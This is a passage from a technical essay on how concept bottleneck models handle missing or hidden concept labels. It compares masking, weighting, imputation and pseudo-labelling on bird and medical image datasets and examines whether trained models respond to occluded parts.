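The ImageNet pipeline comes close to meeting this condition by design. It chooses images for GPT-4.1 to label according to how strongly they activate a unit computed from the original network's features, and the concept predictor receives those same features. (It also spreads the chosen images across the classes, which brings in a little information from outside the image.)

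Laboratory stains are a harder case. Suppose two slides look the same, but a brain scan shows that one patient's tumour lies in the midline, where a certain mutation is common, so the pathologist orders the stain for that patient only. The reason for the order is not visible on the slide, but it is related to the stain's result. A model trained with a masked loss would then learn how common the mutation is among patients whose doctors already suspected it, and its score would be too high for the others.

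A masked score can also be further from the truth than one trained on assumed negatives. Training on assumed negatives gives a score of *p(x)e(x)*. Masking divides that score by the share of similar images that have a label, so the result is never lower. This is a disadvantage when the score from assumed negatives was already nearly right.

| How labels go missing | True probability | Labelled if present | Labelled if absent | Blanks count as "absent" | Blanks masked |
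|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one rate for all | 0.80 | 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Annotators hesitate over yellow | 0.80 | 60% | 90% | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Reports seldom state that a finding is absent | 0.20 | 90% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Only present concepts are recorded | 0.20 | 90% | 0% | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The third row is plausible for a conspicuous finding in radiology reports, which often leave out negative findings. Here, treating missing labels as zeros lowers the score by 0.02, and masking them more than doubles it. The last row is again the case of single positive labels, where a model trained without negatives predicts "present" for everything. Anyone who wants to mask unmentioned findings should first count how often the reports explicitly rule them out.

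### Weighting the labels that remain

If labelling does depend on the answer, inverse-probability weighting can correct the masked loss. The program divides each labelled entry's loss by the probability that an entry of that kind gets a label. At the rates above, a yellow belly counts 1.67 times, as in the correction for recorded positives, and a belly of another colour counts 1/0.9, or 1.11 times. In the example, the 48 labels of "present" count as 80 and the 18 labels of "absent" as 20, so the best score is 0.8.

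To do this, the program needs the labelling rate for each combination of image and answer. It isn't enough to know that 66 of 100 such photographs have a label. Every label would then get the same weight of 1.52, which cancels, and the score would stay at 0.73. (Weights based on the image alone do have a use. A network too simple to fit every photograph will favour the kinds with many labels, and such weights restore the balance between the kinds.)

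The labels alone don't determine the two rates. There are 48 labels of "present", 18 of "absent" and 34 blanks. The true share of yellow bellies would be 82 per cent if all the blanks were yellow and 48 per cent if none were, and every share in between is equally consistent with the labels. To estimate the rates, someone has to check some of the blanks. If an expert examined 17 of them, chosen at random, and found 16 yellow bellies, the estimate for all 34 would be 32. That would bring the total to 80 yellow bellies, of which 60 per cent were labelled, compared with 90 per cent of the other 20.

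Moderate errors in the rates do limited harm, because only their ratio matters and the data contain real negatives. If the rate for yellow bellies were wrongly set to 40 per cent, the weighted score would be 0.86. The same error breaks the correction for data that contain only recorded positives.

Very low rates cause problems even when they are correct. If the belly is visible in only two of 100 photographs taken from a certain angle, each of the two labels counts 50 times, so one careless label outweighs dozens of good ones from other angles.

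### Parts that never get a label

Masking fails for the belly colour of a bird photographed squarely from behind. The belly is hidden, so the CUB worker chooses "not visible" whatever its colour. Labelling therefore doesn't depend on the answer, and the condition for masking seems to hold, but both labelling rates are zero and the formula for the best score becomes zero divided by zero. Inverse-probability weighting also fails, because there are no labels to weight.

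When the missing belly labels are masked, no term in the concept loss depends on the belly score for photographs that hide the belly. Suppose every black-crowned bird in the data has a yellow belly, and no other bird does. One network detects yellow feathers on the underside, and another detects a black crown. Both are right in every side view, so they have the same masked loss. For a black-crowned bird seen from behind, the first gives "yellow belly" a low score and the second gives it a high one. The labels for this concept cannot distinguish the two networks, so which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the other concepts.

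If "yellow belly" describes the bird, the second network gives the better answer, but only by luck. If it describes the picture, masking is a mistake, because it discards the correct zeros that would have trained the network to give a low score when no yellow is visible.

Entries other than hidden parts can also have a labelling rate of zero. If a detector looks for trees only in photographs from certain classes, and buses are not among them, a masked loss has no term for trees behind buses. Some of the additional high scores in the masked ImageNet model may therefore be guesses carried over from other classes.

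*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* leaves a different gap. For each concept, it labels images that activate the relevant unit most strongly and images that don't activate it at all. If thousands of images activate the unit, those that activate it weakly get no labels. This gap is less worrying than the one for rear views, because the network can interpolate between the two labelled groups. But the unlabelled images probably include many of the doubtful cases, such as small or half-hidden examples.

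Constraining the score for a part that is never visible requires filling in the missing label from another source, such as another photograph of the same bird or its species label.

### Weighting labels by certainty

A mask can take values between 0 and 1. Saralajew and colleagues weighted the loss on each of CUB's image-level labels by certainty, from 0.1 for "not visible" to 1 for "definitely". They summed the weighted losses without dividing by the total weight, so a photograph with mostly uncertain answers has less influence than a clear one.

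The effect of the 0.1 depends on how often similar photographs show the part. The table assumes that 80 per cent of the birds have yellow bellies, that workers label every visible belly correctly and mark the label "definitely", and that every hidden belly is stored as 0.

| Share of similar photographs that show the belly | Hidden bellies count fully as "absent" | Hidden bellies count with weight 0.1 | Hidden bellies masked |
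|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Undetermined |

When half the bellies are visible, giving the zeros for hidden bellies a weight of 0.1 works nearly as well as masking them. When hardly any are visible, the many weak zeros outweigh the few good labels, and when none are, the small weight has the same effect as a full one. Saralajew and colleagues' weights therefore train the network to predict "no yellow belly" from a rear view. That fits their view that concepts should be visible in the image, but it doesn't suit a user who wants to know whether the bird has a yellow belly.

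(The scores in their own model cannot reach most of these values. It applies the usual sigmoid function to a similarity between −1 and 1, which gives scores between 0.27 and 0.73. The direction of the effect is the same.)

The weights for "guessing" and "probably" change the best score only where similar photographs have both certain and uncertain answers. If all the photographs of one kind are dim and every worker was guessing, each label has a weight of 0.4, the weights cancel, and the best score is the share of guesses that were "yellow". The weights also cannot correct a bias in the guesses, such as a habit of calling every shaded belly buff.

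Saralajew and colleagues did not train a version without the certainty weights, so their results don't show how much the weights helped. Their most restricted model, which can use only small patches of the photograph for each concept, had an AUROC of 70 per cent on the image-level labels, compared with 64 for an ordinary CBM and 67 for a concept embedding model. On the class-level labels, where all weights were 1, it had 83 per cent, compared with 89 and 90 for the other two. The certainty weights might explain why the restricted model did relatively better on image-level labels. But a model limited to small patches may suit labels for individual photographs anyway, and the models also differed in their networks and in how the photographs were cropped, so I consider this weak evidence.

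### Predicting the species from the workers' labels

Leaving an entry out of the concept loss doesn't help a label predictor that trains on the stored labels, because it still needs an input for every concept. One solution is to encode each concept as +1 for present, −1 for absent and 0 for unknown. In the earlier example with 100 warblers and 100 sparrows, a linear predictor can then give the correct probability of a warbler, which is 90 per cent for a yellow belly, 10 per cent for a belly of another colour and 50 per cent for a hidden belly. This works because the evidence from a hidden belly happens to lie exactly halfway between the evidence from the other two.

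A linear predictor that is right about visible bellies, yellow or not, is usually wrong about hidden ones. If 30 per cent of the sparrows had yellow bellies instead of 10 per cent, it would give a bird with a hidden belly a 40 per cent chance of being a warbler, although the correct figure is still 50 per cent. A second column that records whether the belly is visible would solve this.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the three values on CUB. They set workers' answers below a chosen level of certainty to 0, then trained classifiers to predict the species from the answers for the 112 concepts, without the photographs. The classifiers were logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The highest accuracy was the 37.5 per cent mentioned earlier, while random guessing would give 0.5 per cent.

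| Answers set to 0 | Species accuracy reported |
|---|---|
| None | 37.50% |
| "Not visible" | 37.50% (neural network), 36.02% (trees), 32.46% (logistic regression) |
| "Not visible" and "guessing" | 35.45% |
| Everything except "definitely" | 25.34% |

Separating hidden parts from absent ones did not change the best result. This is somewhat surprising, because the second row gives the classifiers more information than the first. In the first row, a hidden belly and a grey one both have −1 for "yellow belly", while in the second they have different values. The only information lost is the occasional answer that a worker marked as both present and not visible.

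The most likely explanation is that whether a part is hidden depends mostly on the pose, which reveals little about the species. The other 111 concepts may also make up for one misleading −1, and often reveal that a part is hidden. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, because chance can easily move a result on 5,794 test photographs by half a percentage point, and the training set had only about 24 photographs per species.

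On CUB, storing "not visible" as "absent" rather than as unknown seems to make little difference to a label predictor trained on human answers. The test did not evaluate the concept predictor, since no network had to find a concept in a photograph.

The last row, which keeps only the "definitely" answers, is more useful for deciding what to mask. Accuracy there falls to 25.34 per cent. Most of that fall comes after the "not visible" and "guessing" answers have already been removed, so the "probably" answers must contain a good deal of information about the species. The two-point drop when guesses are removed is smaller than the gap between the classifiers in the second row, so it may mean little. Anyone who masks CUB's image-level labels in order to describe the bird should mask "not visible" and keep the "probably" answers.

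## What does filling in missing labels achieve?

When a photo shows a bird from behind, a masked loss does not constrain the "yellow belly" score for that photo. Imputation replaces the missing label with an estimate, which becomes the training target. The estimate can be a fraction such as 0.7, because the cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the score is also 0.7. Whether the estimate improves the score depends on where it comes from.

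### The value that would be right

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 similar photographs show birds with yellow bellies, and the annotators left 48 labels of "present", 18 of "absent" and 34 blanks. If every blank gets the value *v*, the best score is

$$q = \frac{48 + 34v}{100}$$

The value *v* would have to be 0.94 to bring the score to the true 0.80, because 32 of the 34 unlabelled birds have yellow bellies. The right value is therefore the share of yellow bellies among the unlabelled birds, which can't be calculated from the recorded labels.

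| Value for the 34 blanks | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.30, the share across the whole dataset | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| The network's own score | 0.73 |
| 0.94, the true share among the blanks | 0.80 |

A network that fills the gaps with its own scores ends up at 0.73, exactly the same as with masking, because those scores add no information. Irvin and colleagues' chest x-ray results fit this. Filling uncertain labels with an earlier model's predictions, rather than skipping them, changed the AUROC by at most 0.004 for four of the five findings.

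If no similar photograph has a label, the best score is simply *v*. For hidden parts, the network learns whatever the filling scheme supplies.

### One number for every gap

Filling in a missing label with 0.5, which is meant to express ignorance, gives a value ten times too high for a concept that 5 per cent of birds have. Using the base rate, the concept's share among the labelled entries, avoids this error but assumes that the missing cases resemble the labelled ones across the whole dataset. The ducks on water did not fit this assumption, so the share of yellow bellies was 38 per cent among the labelled entries, while the true share was 30 per cent.

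Filling in missing labels with any constant shifts the scores towards that constant, most strongly where most labels are missing. If the constant is the base rate, 0.30, every bird seen from behind gets a "yellow belly" score of 0.30, whether it has the head of a crow or a yellow warbler.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* labels findings in CheXpert's chest x-rays as 0.5 if they are marked uncertain and 0 if they are unknown, which again treats unknown findings as absent. The 0.5 is probably too low for "possible atelectasis", which usually means that atelectasis is present.

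### Filling from the species

A bird's species is a good clue to the colour of its belly. Consider again the 100 warblers and 100 sparrows, where 90 of the warblers and 10 of the sparrows have yellow bellies, and the belly is hidden in 40 per cent of the photographs. Suppose a program fills in the missing labels by majority vote within each species, entering 1 (yellow) for every hidden warbler belly and 0 for every hidden sparrow belly.

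In a group of similar photographs taken from behind, let *w* be the share that show warblers. The warbler photographs have a stored 1 for "yellow belly" and the rest have a 0, so the best score for that concept is *w*. This is also the best estimate of the probability that the bird is a warbler, so the concept score duplicates the class score.

The program could instead enter each species' share of yellow bellies, 0.9 or 0.1. The best score is then

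$$q = 0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$$

This is a better estimate, and it is correct on average if hidden bellies are yellow as often as visible ones within each species. But it is still a rescaled class probability, and it ignores anything else the picture shows about the individual bird. If the ten warblers without yellow bellies were all females with dull crowns, a dull-crowned warbler seen from behind would get 0.9 when the right answer is 0.

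The label predictor also learns to give too much weight to the belly. With the 1s and 0s filled in, 94 warblers and six sparrows are labelled as having a yellow belly, so a 1 means a 94 per cent chance of a warbler instead of 90 per cent. If 90 per cent of the photographs hid the belly, the chance would be 99 per cent. When a user asks why the model chose "warbler", the answer may be a yellow belly that the model inferred from the species.

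Class accuracy can't reveal this problem. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* used graded labels to correct a model's concepts at test time, and species accuracy was markedly higher with labels averaged over a species than with those of individual workers. Labels that reveal the species should raise species accuracy however well or badly they describe the photograph.

### Filling from similar photographs

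Two photographs of birds may resemble each other in ways that the species name doesn't capture. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu et al., 2025) assumes that every training photograph has a class label, but only a few have concept labels, and those few have all of them. It fills in the missing concept labels with estimates, called pseudo-labels, and uses them as labels in training.

A visual encoder network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. For an unlabelled photograph, the program finds the *k* labelled photographs whose lists are closest by cosine distance and averages their concept labels, with weights inversely proportional to distance. If *k* is 2 and the neighbours lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If only the nearer bird is labelled as having a yellow belly, the unlabelled photograph gets a pseudo-label of 0.75 for that concept.

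Hu and colleagues found that a model trained on these pseudo-labels could predict concepts without tying them to the right image features, so they added an alignment step. Their model extends the concept embedding model and, like it, has a list of numbers for each concept. It compares this list with the image features at every position in the picture to produce a heatmap, then marks the concept as present if the heatmap's average exceeds a threshold. An alignment loss penalises disagreement between this result and the neighbours' pseudo-label, and training minimises this loss together with the class loss and the ordinary concept loss.

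Averaging can put small parts at a disadvantage. A heatmap that is strong on a small belly and weak elsewhere has a low average, so a vague match across the whole picture can have a higher one. The evidence that the heatmaps fall on the right parts consists of example pictures.

The table gives concept accuracy followed by class accuracy, both in per cent, for three of the four datasets. AwA2 contains photographs of animals, and 7-point contains images of skin lesions. The last row is for an ordinary concept embedding model.

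| Share of photographs with concept labels | CUB | AwA2 | 7-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 88.99 / 66.72 | 85.05 / 89.02 | 66.58 / 66.84 |
| 5% | 90.04 / 67.43 | 95.42 / 89.37 | 70.98 / 68.77 |
| 10% | 90.88 / 67.67 | 96.48 / 89.77 | 73.67 / 70.09 |
| 20% | 92.09 / 70.07 | 96.81 / 90.44 | 76.52 / 74.56 |
| All | 96.39 / 79.82 | 95.91 / 87.00 | 77.15 / 75.85 |

On AwA2, using 10 per cent of the labels worked as well as using all of them. On CUB, species accuracy was 12 points lower, a larger gap than the paper's phrase "slightly inferior" suggests.

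Labels on CUB are also less scarce than they appear. Concept accuracies as high as 96 per cent are typical of class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. With such labels, one labelled photograph per species would be enough to fill every gap without error, because the species of every training photograph is known and the labels could be copied to the others of that species. The neighbour search would then be estimating labels that the species already determines. The concept labels of AwA2 also come from a table with one row per class.

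The missing labels also differ from those that hidden parts leave. Hu and colleagues kept the concept labels of a set number of photographs per class and removed all of them from the rest, whatever the pose. When a bird's belly is hidden, only the belly labels are missing, but they are missing from every photograph taken at that angle. The nearest labelled neighbours of a bird seen from behind would then be birds seen from other angles, whose features are less similar. If the dataset stores hidden parts as 0, there will be close neighbours in the same pose, and the method will copy their false zeros into the missing labels.

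In Hu and colleagues' tests, the neighbours' labels mattered much only when one photograph per species was labelled. They then raised species accuracy from 59.89 to 66.72 per cent. With 10 per cent of CUB labelled, removing them from the full method and keeping the heatmap answers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.02 per cent for concepts (against 90.88 with them) and 67.28 per cent for species. With the same 10 per cent labelled, an ordinary concept embedding model trained on the neighbours' labels, without the alignment step, reached 84.03 per cent for concepts. None of the comparisons included a model that simply masks the missing labels, so the benefit over masking is unknown.

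A separate paper by Bae, Shin and Lee, also titled *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, focuses on limiting the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. It reports large savings in labelling cost with no loss of prediction performance.

### Do the concepts hold up as well as the classes?

Concept accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts concepts, because most concepts are absent from most images. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retested Hu and colleagues' method on medical images and also measured AUROC, where random guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives averages over five runs with 10 per cent of the concept labels.

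| Images | Method | Concept accuracy | Concept AUROC | Class AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta ultrasound | Hu and colleagues | 73.8% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| Placenta ultrasound | Yang and colleagues | 81.6% | 64.4% | 88.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | Hu and colleagues | 71.4% | 52.9% | 62.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | Yang and colleagues | 72.5% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Skin | Hu and colleagues | 88.0% | 53.1% | 69.9% |
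| Skin | Yang and colleagues | 88.3% | 54.6% | 70.5% |

On the skin images, Hu and colleagues' method got 88 per cent of the concept labels right but was poor at ranking images with a concept above images without it. On the placenta scans, it ranked disease severity well, although its concept scores were close to chance. The diagnosis must have relied on information in the embeddings that the named concepts don't describe.

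Missing labels are only part of the problem. Even with every label available, a concept embedding model reached a concept AUROC of 59 to 62 per cent on these datasets. The test sets are also small, with only about 50 breast scans.

Yang and colleagues blame the encoder, which learned its features from ImageNet's everyday pictures, so the scans it retrieves as similar may not be medically similar. In their version, the encoder keeps training on the medical images, and each position in a scan exchanges information with similar positions. This revised search alone raised concept AUROC on the placenta scans from 55.8 to 63.9 per cent, which is still too low for a doctor to rely on the concepts.

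Another approach leaves the missing labels unfilled and tries to make better use of the existing ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) sorts a network's internal filters (units that respond to visual patterns) into 16 groups. Its model, LDCBM, is a standard CBM with an extra loss term that makes filters respond similarly within a group and differently across groups. The idea is that a few labels are more useful if each group already responds to one concept.

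| Model on CUB | Concept accuracy, all labels | Concept accuracy, 10% | Species accuracy, all labels | Species accuracy, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 90.8% | 85.5% | 65.3% | 10.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 91.5% | 90.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| LDCBM | 90.6% | 88.3% | 68.7% | 63.5% |

LDCBM kept between 92 and 93 per cent of its species accuracy. Its concept accuracy fell from 90.6 to 88.3 per cent. That is 97 per cent of the original value, but comparing it with the species figure is misleading, because a predictor that answered "absent" to everything would score 90 per cent at Koh and colleagues' average ratio of one 1 to nine 0s, and 80 per cent if one label in five were a 1. Against either baseline, the drop is substantial. LDCBM's share of wrong concept labels rose by a quarter, and it lost more concept accuracy than the concept embedding model did.

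The plain CBM's 10.4 per cent is the most striking number. Hu and colleagues saw a similar collapse, to 9.84 per cent, when they trained a CBM on neighbours' labels. It is surprising that one extra loss term would prevent such a collapse, and Huang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also don't specify how they chose which labels to remove or how the concept loss handled the missing labels, so the result can't be applied to hidden parts.

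### Labels from a detector or a language model

An outside model can label concepts that no person has checked, as OWLv2 and GPT-4.1 did in the ImageNet pipelines. Using its output as the label assumes that it detects the concept when it appears and doesn't report it otherwise. A language model may instead label the concept by what the species usually looks like rather than what the image shows, which amounts to filling in the label from the class.

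Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to control such errors. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class. Grounding DINO, a detector similar to OWLv2, searches each image for the features of its class and gives every box it draws a confidence between 0 and 1. The image's concept set contains all concepts with a confidence of at least 1 − λ. λ is the same for every image, and a larger λ admits more concepts.

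To choose λ, Li and Huai set aside 20 per cent of the training images for calibration and compute three losses on them:

- Discriminability is low when the selected concepts match the image closely, relative to the concepts of all other classes.
- Coverage is low when every concept on the class's list has a selected concept close to it in meaning.
- Diversity is low when the selected concepts keep most of the variety in meaning on the list.

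For a coverage target of 0.2 and 1,000 calibration images, they take the smallest λ whose average loss is at most 0.1992 (0.2 − 0.8/1,000). The deduction allows for a new image that isn't in the calibration set. They repeat this for the other two losses and use the largest of the three λ values.

Their theorem then guarantees that each expected loss for a new image stays within its target, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. A random split makes the training images exchangeable, but this assumption would fail for a user whose photographs come from a wooded garden where branches hide more of each bird. The proof also requires that some λ meet the target. If none does, the procedure sets λ to 1, and the bound may not hold.

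Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't limit the share of wrong labels. All three losses fall or stay the same whenever the set grows, whether or not the added concept is in the picture. If the detector wrongly reports a yellow belly on a warbler seen from behind, adding that label can't raise any of the three losses. The paper credits the discriminability criterion with rejecting a false "yellow eyes" in one example, but by the paper's definition, a concept drops out only if the detector's confidence is below the cut-off.

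The CUB results also seem inconsistent with the printed discriminability formula, which compares one species' concepts with those of the 199 others. If the species' concept lists are similar in length, the formula gives a loss of about 0.99, yet the paper reports meeting a target of 0.7. The experiments presumably used a scaled version of the formula that the paper doesn't describe.

After this selection, the training data contain a 1 for each selected concept and a 0 for everything else. A hidden belly, a doubtful detection and a concept from another class's list are all treated as absent. The labels don't record the uncertainty that was used to select them.

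Li and Huai also create new examples of rare concepts. They cut the concept out of one training image, paste it into another image of the associated class where it covers no reliably detected concept, and set the label to 1. If a belly is pasted beside a bird, the label is true of the picture but not of that bird. Adding these examples raised accuracy on the worst-classified species in CUB from 20 to 25 per cent. Overall accuracy was 75.5 per cent, against 74.4 for the best competing method. These figures don't measure whether the concept labels are correct.

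### Asking people for probabilities

A person who can't see a bird's belly may still know that yellow is likely and purple is not. CUB's certainty codes can't record this, so *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* introduces CUB-S, a new set of labels for part of CUB's test set. Each of 89 people recruited online answered all 28 questions for two photographs, giving 4,984 answers. They ticked every option they found plausible and set a slider from 0 to 100 for each one they ticked. Unticked options count as 0. The researchers favoured difficult photographs, and their models had misclassified about half of those chosen.

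When a bird's back was out of sight, participants had to express that through the bars, and some did it well. In one published example, a participant divided 100 points sensibly among several tail shapes. In another, a participant gave very inaccurate probabilities for the shape of a hidden wing.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that options they rated at 70 were right about 70 per cent of the time. Many easy ratings of 0, for colours such as purple, improved their calibration. Their low ratings tended to be too low and their high ratings too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common values. Leaving an option unticked saves effort, but it records unlikely options as impossible.

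These results don't separate hidden parts from visible ones, and the standard of comparison is weakest for hidden parts. The researchers treated the original CUB answers, averaged over each species, as correct, but cautioned that they are not definitive. By that standard, a participant who recognises the species and remembers its wings does better than one who sees only a branch and spreads the points evenly, even though the even spread may be the more honest answer about the photograph.

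CUB-S is too small to train a bird classifier. A developer who wants graded labels for the training photographs therefore has to convert CUB's certainty codes, deciding what number "probably" stands for and which options the doubt applies to. The paper found that both decisions affected species accuracy when people's answers replaced the model's concepts, and spreading the doubt over all the options could substantially harm that accuracy.

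### One value or several

Each of these schemes replaces a missing label with a single number, which later calculations use as if it had been observed. Suppose 60 of 100 similar photographs have belly labels, 48 of those 60 are yellow, and whether a label is missing doesn't depend on colour. The estimated share of yellow bellies is 0.80, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.052. Filling the other 40 gaps with 0.8 and treating all 100 values as data leaves the estimate at 0.80 but shrinks the standard error to 0.031, even though nobody has looked at any more birds.

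Multiple imputation, a standard statistical method, avoids this by making several completed copies of the dataset. For each copy, the program draws a plausible share of yellow bellies, given the 60 labels, then fills each gap with a 1 with that probability, and otherwise with a 0. The differences between copies measure how much uncertainty the missing labels add. Here, the variance within each copy averages 0.0016 and the variance between copies is 0.0011. Together they give a standard error of 0.052 again, which is the correct value for 60 real labels.

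The same thing happens when a filled value reaches the label predictor. In the warbler example with correct concept values, a yellow belly gives a 90 per cent chance of a warbler and any other belly gives 10 per cent. Filling a hidden belly with 0.5 gives 50 per cent. Drawing the value repeatedly gives 90 per cent on half the draws and 10 per cent on the rest. The average is still 50 per cent, but only the draws show that seeing the belly would nearly settle which species the bird is. A bird whose visible features were evenly balanced between the two species would get 50 per cent on every draw.

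Sampling the missing labels changes little for the concept predictor alone. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so many draws with a 70 per cent chance of a 1 give the same average loss as a stored label of 0.7. The benefit comes from training a separate model on each sampled copy of the data and comparing the models' predictions, which multiplies the computation needed. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Li and Huai do this.

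On CUB, the program also has to draw one answer per question, and then fill in all 15 belly colours, for example, from that answer. If yellow and grey each have a probability of 0.5 and the program draws them separately, half of the completed birds will have a belly that is both colours or neither.

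## Do trained models respond to hidden parts, and how should a person correct them?

Researchers can test how a trained model responds to a hidden belly, whatever value the training data hold for it, by covering the belly in a photograph and checking whether the "yellow belly" score falls. In most published tests the score hardly falls, because the colour can be predicted from the rest of the bird. This matters to anyone who wants to correct the model's concepts, especially when the photograph doesn't show the part in question.

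### Covering a part and watching the score

Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on two models trained on CUB's class-level labels. One was a concept embedding model, which computes a score between 0 and 1 for each concept but gives its label predictor a longer list of numbers per concept. The other was their patch-limited model, which compares every 33-by-33-pixel patch of a 224-by-224-pixel picture with a learned pattern for the concept and uses the best match as the score, on a scale from −1 to 1. A patch of the belly therefore contains no information about the head, but the best match for "yellow belly" may still be a patch of the head.

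For each concept labelled as present, the researchers blurred the matching part of the bird. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part. The table gives the average drop in the concept score. The control figures were calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Blurred area | Concept embedding model (0 to 1) | Patch-limited model (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching part | 0.034 | 0.437 |
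| Unrelated part | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| Random area | 0.017 | 0.082 |

The two columns use different scales, and the models differ in their networks and image cropping, so only comparisons within a column are safe. In the concept embedding model, blurring the belly lowers the "yellow belly" score barely more than blurring another part does. Yet blurring the part a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. A user could therefore see the prediction change from warbler to sparrow while the concept scores stayed almost the same.

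The likely reason is that the lists contain information about the species that the scores lack. When Saralajew and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the scores alone, it identified 69.7 per cent of the species, compared with 75.0 per cent for one fitted to the lists and 76.9 per cent for the model itself.

The patch-limited model responds much more on average, but its response differs greatly between the head and other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755. For concepts on other parts, blurring the matching part lowered the score by only 0.135.

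Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024) covered parts with black patches instead. They measured how much each concept score changed, up or down, when a patch covered the concept's own part and when it covered a different part. They used CUB and ten object types from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | CUB, own part | CUB, other part | COCO, own object | COCO, other object |
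|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The small size of these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averages include all 112 CUB concepts, most of which are absent from any one bird. Covering a grey belly should not change a "yellow belly" score that is already near 0. If one concept in ten were present and its score fell from 1 to 0, the average change would still be only 0.1. Comparing the columns gives better evidence. If a predictor used only the relevant part, its values for the other parts would be near 0, but on CUB the two columns are almost equal. In one of the paper's examples, covering the tail does not change the predicted tail colour. Raman and colleagues attribute this to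 the model inferring the colour from the body or head.

The gap is wider on COCO for the ordinary and probabilistic CBMs, perhaps because a bowl is weaker evidence of a spoon than a bird's head is of its tail. Raman and colleagues also made artificial pictures in which each position independently held a square or a triangle. The ordinary CBM's scores moved by 0.500 when a patch covered the shape in question and by 0.052 when it covered another. So an ordinary CBM can learn to use the right part of the picture when the other parts contain no clues. The concept embedding model did not learn this, and its scores moved almost as much when the patch covered another shape (0.355) as when it covered the shape in question (0.380).

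Label-free CBMs get their concepts from general-purpose vision and language models instead of human annotators. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them by blacking out a box around the part each concept describes. The paper's own model, LCBM, learns a typical image feature for each concept and uses an extra loss to tie the concept's score to the patches resembling that feature. On CUB, the scores of present concepts kept 79 per cent of their value in LCBM and 87 and 90 per cent in the other two. LCBM's average score works out at roughly 0.85 before the deletion and 0.68 after it, so even LCBM would, on average, still mark the concept as present at the usual threshold of 0.5.

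A network may react oddly to black boxes and blurs, which don't occur in ordinary bird photographs. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* by comparing unaltered pictures. They tested CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase and that many label-free CBMs use to detect concepts. For CUB, the concepts were parts such as the wings, beak or tail. Pictures showing the part averaged 15.58, pictures of the same class that didn't show it averaged 15.61, and pictures of a different class that lacked the concept averaged 12.73. In repeated random samples, the same-class pictures without the part had the higher average half of the time, so CLIP did no better than chance at telling whether the part was in view. A developer who uses CLIP's scores as concept labels would give hidden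 tails much the same labels as visible ones.

### Where the patch-limited model looks

Each score in the patch-limited model comes from one small patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could trace it to a place on the bird. They counted a score as well placed if its patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the part's keypoint. They trained the model once on class-level labels and once on image-level labels, and the table gives the share of well-placed scores for each.

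| Part the concept describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The test included a concept only if the part was visible, so hidden bellies in the test pictures don't explain the low figure for the body. The model trained on class-level labels usually predicted belly or breast colour from somewhere else in the picture, mostly the head.

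Class-level labels give every picture of a species the same concepts. Training on them favours a "yellow belly" detector that recognises the species from its head, because it matches the labels even where the belly is hidden. A detector that responds to yellow belly feathers doesn't match them in those pictures. If the labels instead record what each picture shows, training favours the detector that responds to the feathers.

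Class-level labels are a cause as well as hidden parts. They also mark a grey-bellied female as yellow-bellied, and the head detector matches that label as long as her head is recognisable. Even if every belly in CUB were visible, training on these labels would still favour whatever identifies the species most reliably.

Image-level labels moved the model's attention towards the body and wings but had little effect for tails and legs. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too close to the edge of the bird for the model's coarse grid of patches. In a stricter test, they took pairs of concepts with the same description, such as a yellow belly and a yellow wing, and checked whether the patch lay closer to the right part than to the other. It did in 56.9 per cent of cases with image-level labels and 51.9 per cent with class-level labels, where chance is 50 per cent.

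### Is it a mistake to infer the belly from the head?

If "yellow belly" describes the bird rather than the picture, a model that dropped its score to 0 whenever something covered the belly would ignore good evidence, and the occlusion tests would penalise models for making a sensible inference.

Raman and colleagues prove a result that shows how accurate such inferences can be. Suppose that several other concepts can each settle the value of "yellow belly" with at least 95 per cent certainty, and that each of these clues appears in at least half of the photographs. With five clues, their theorem limits the error of a predictor that uses only the clues to

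$$0.05 + (1-0.5)^5 \approx 0.08$$

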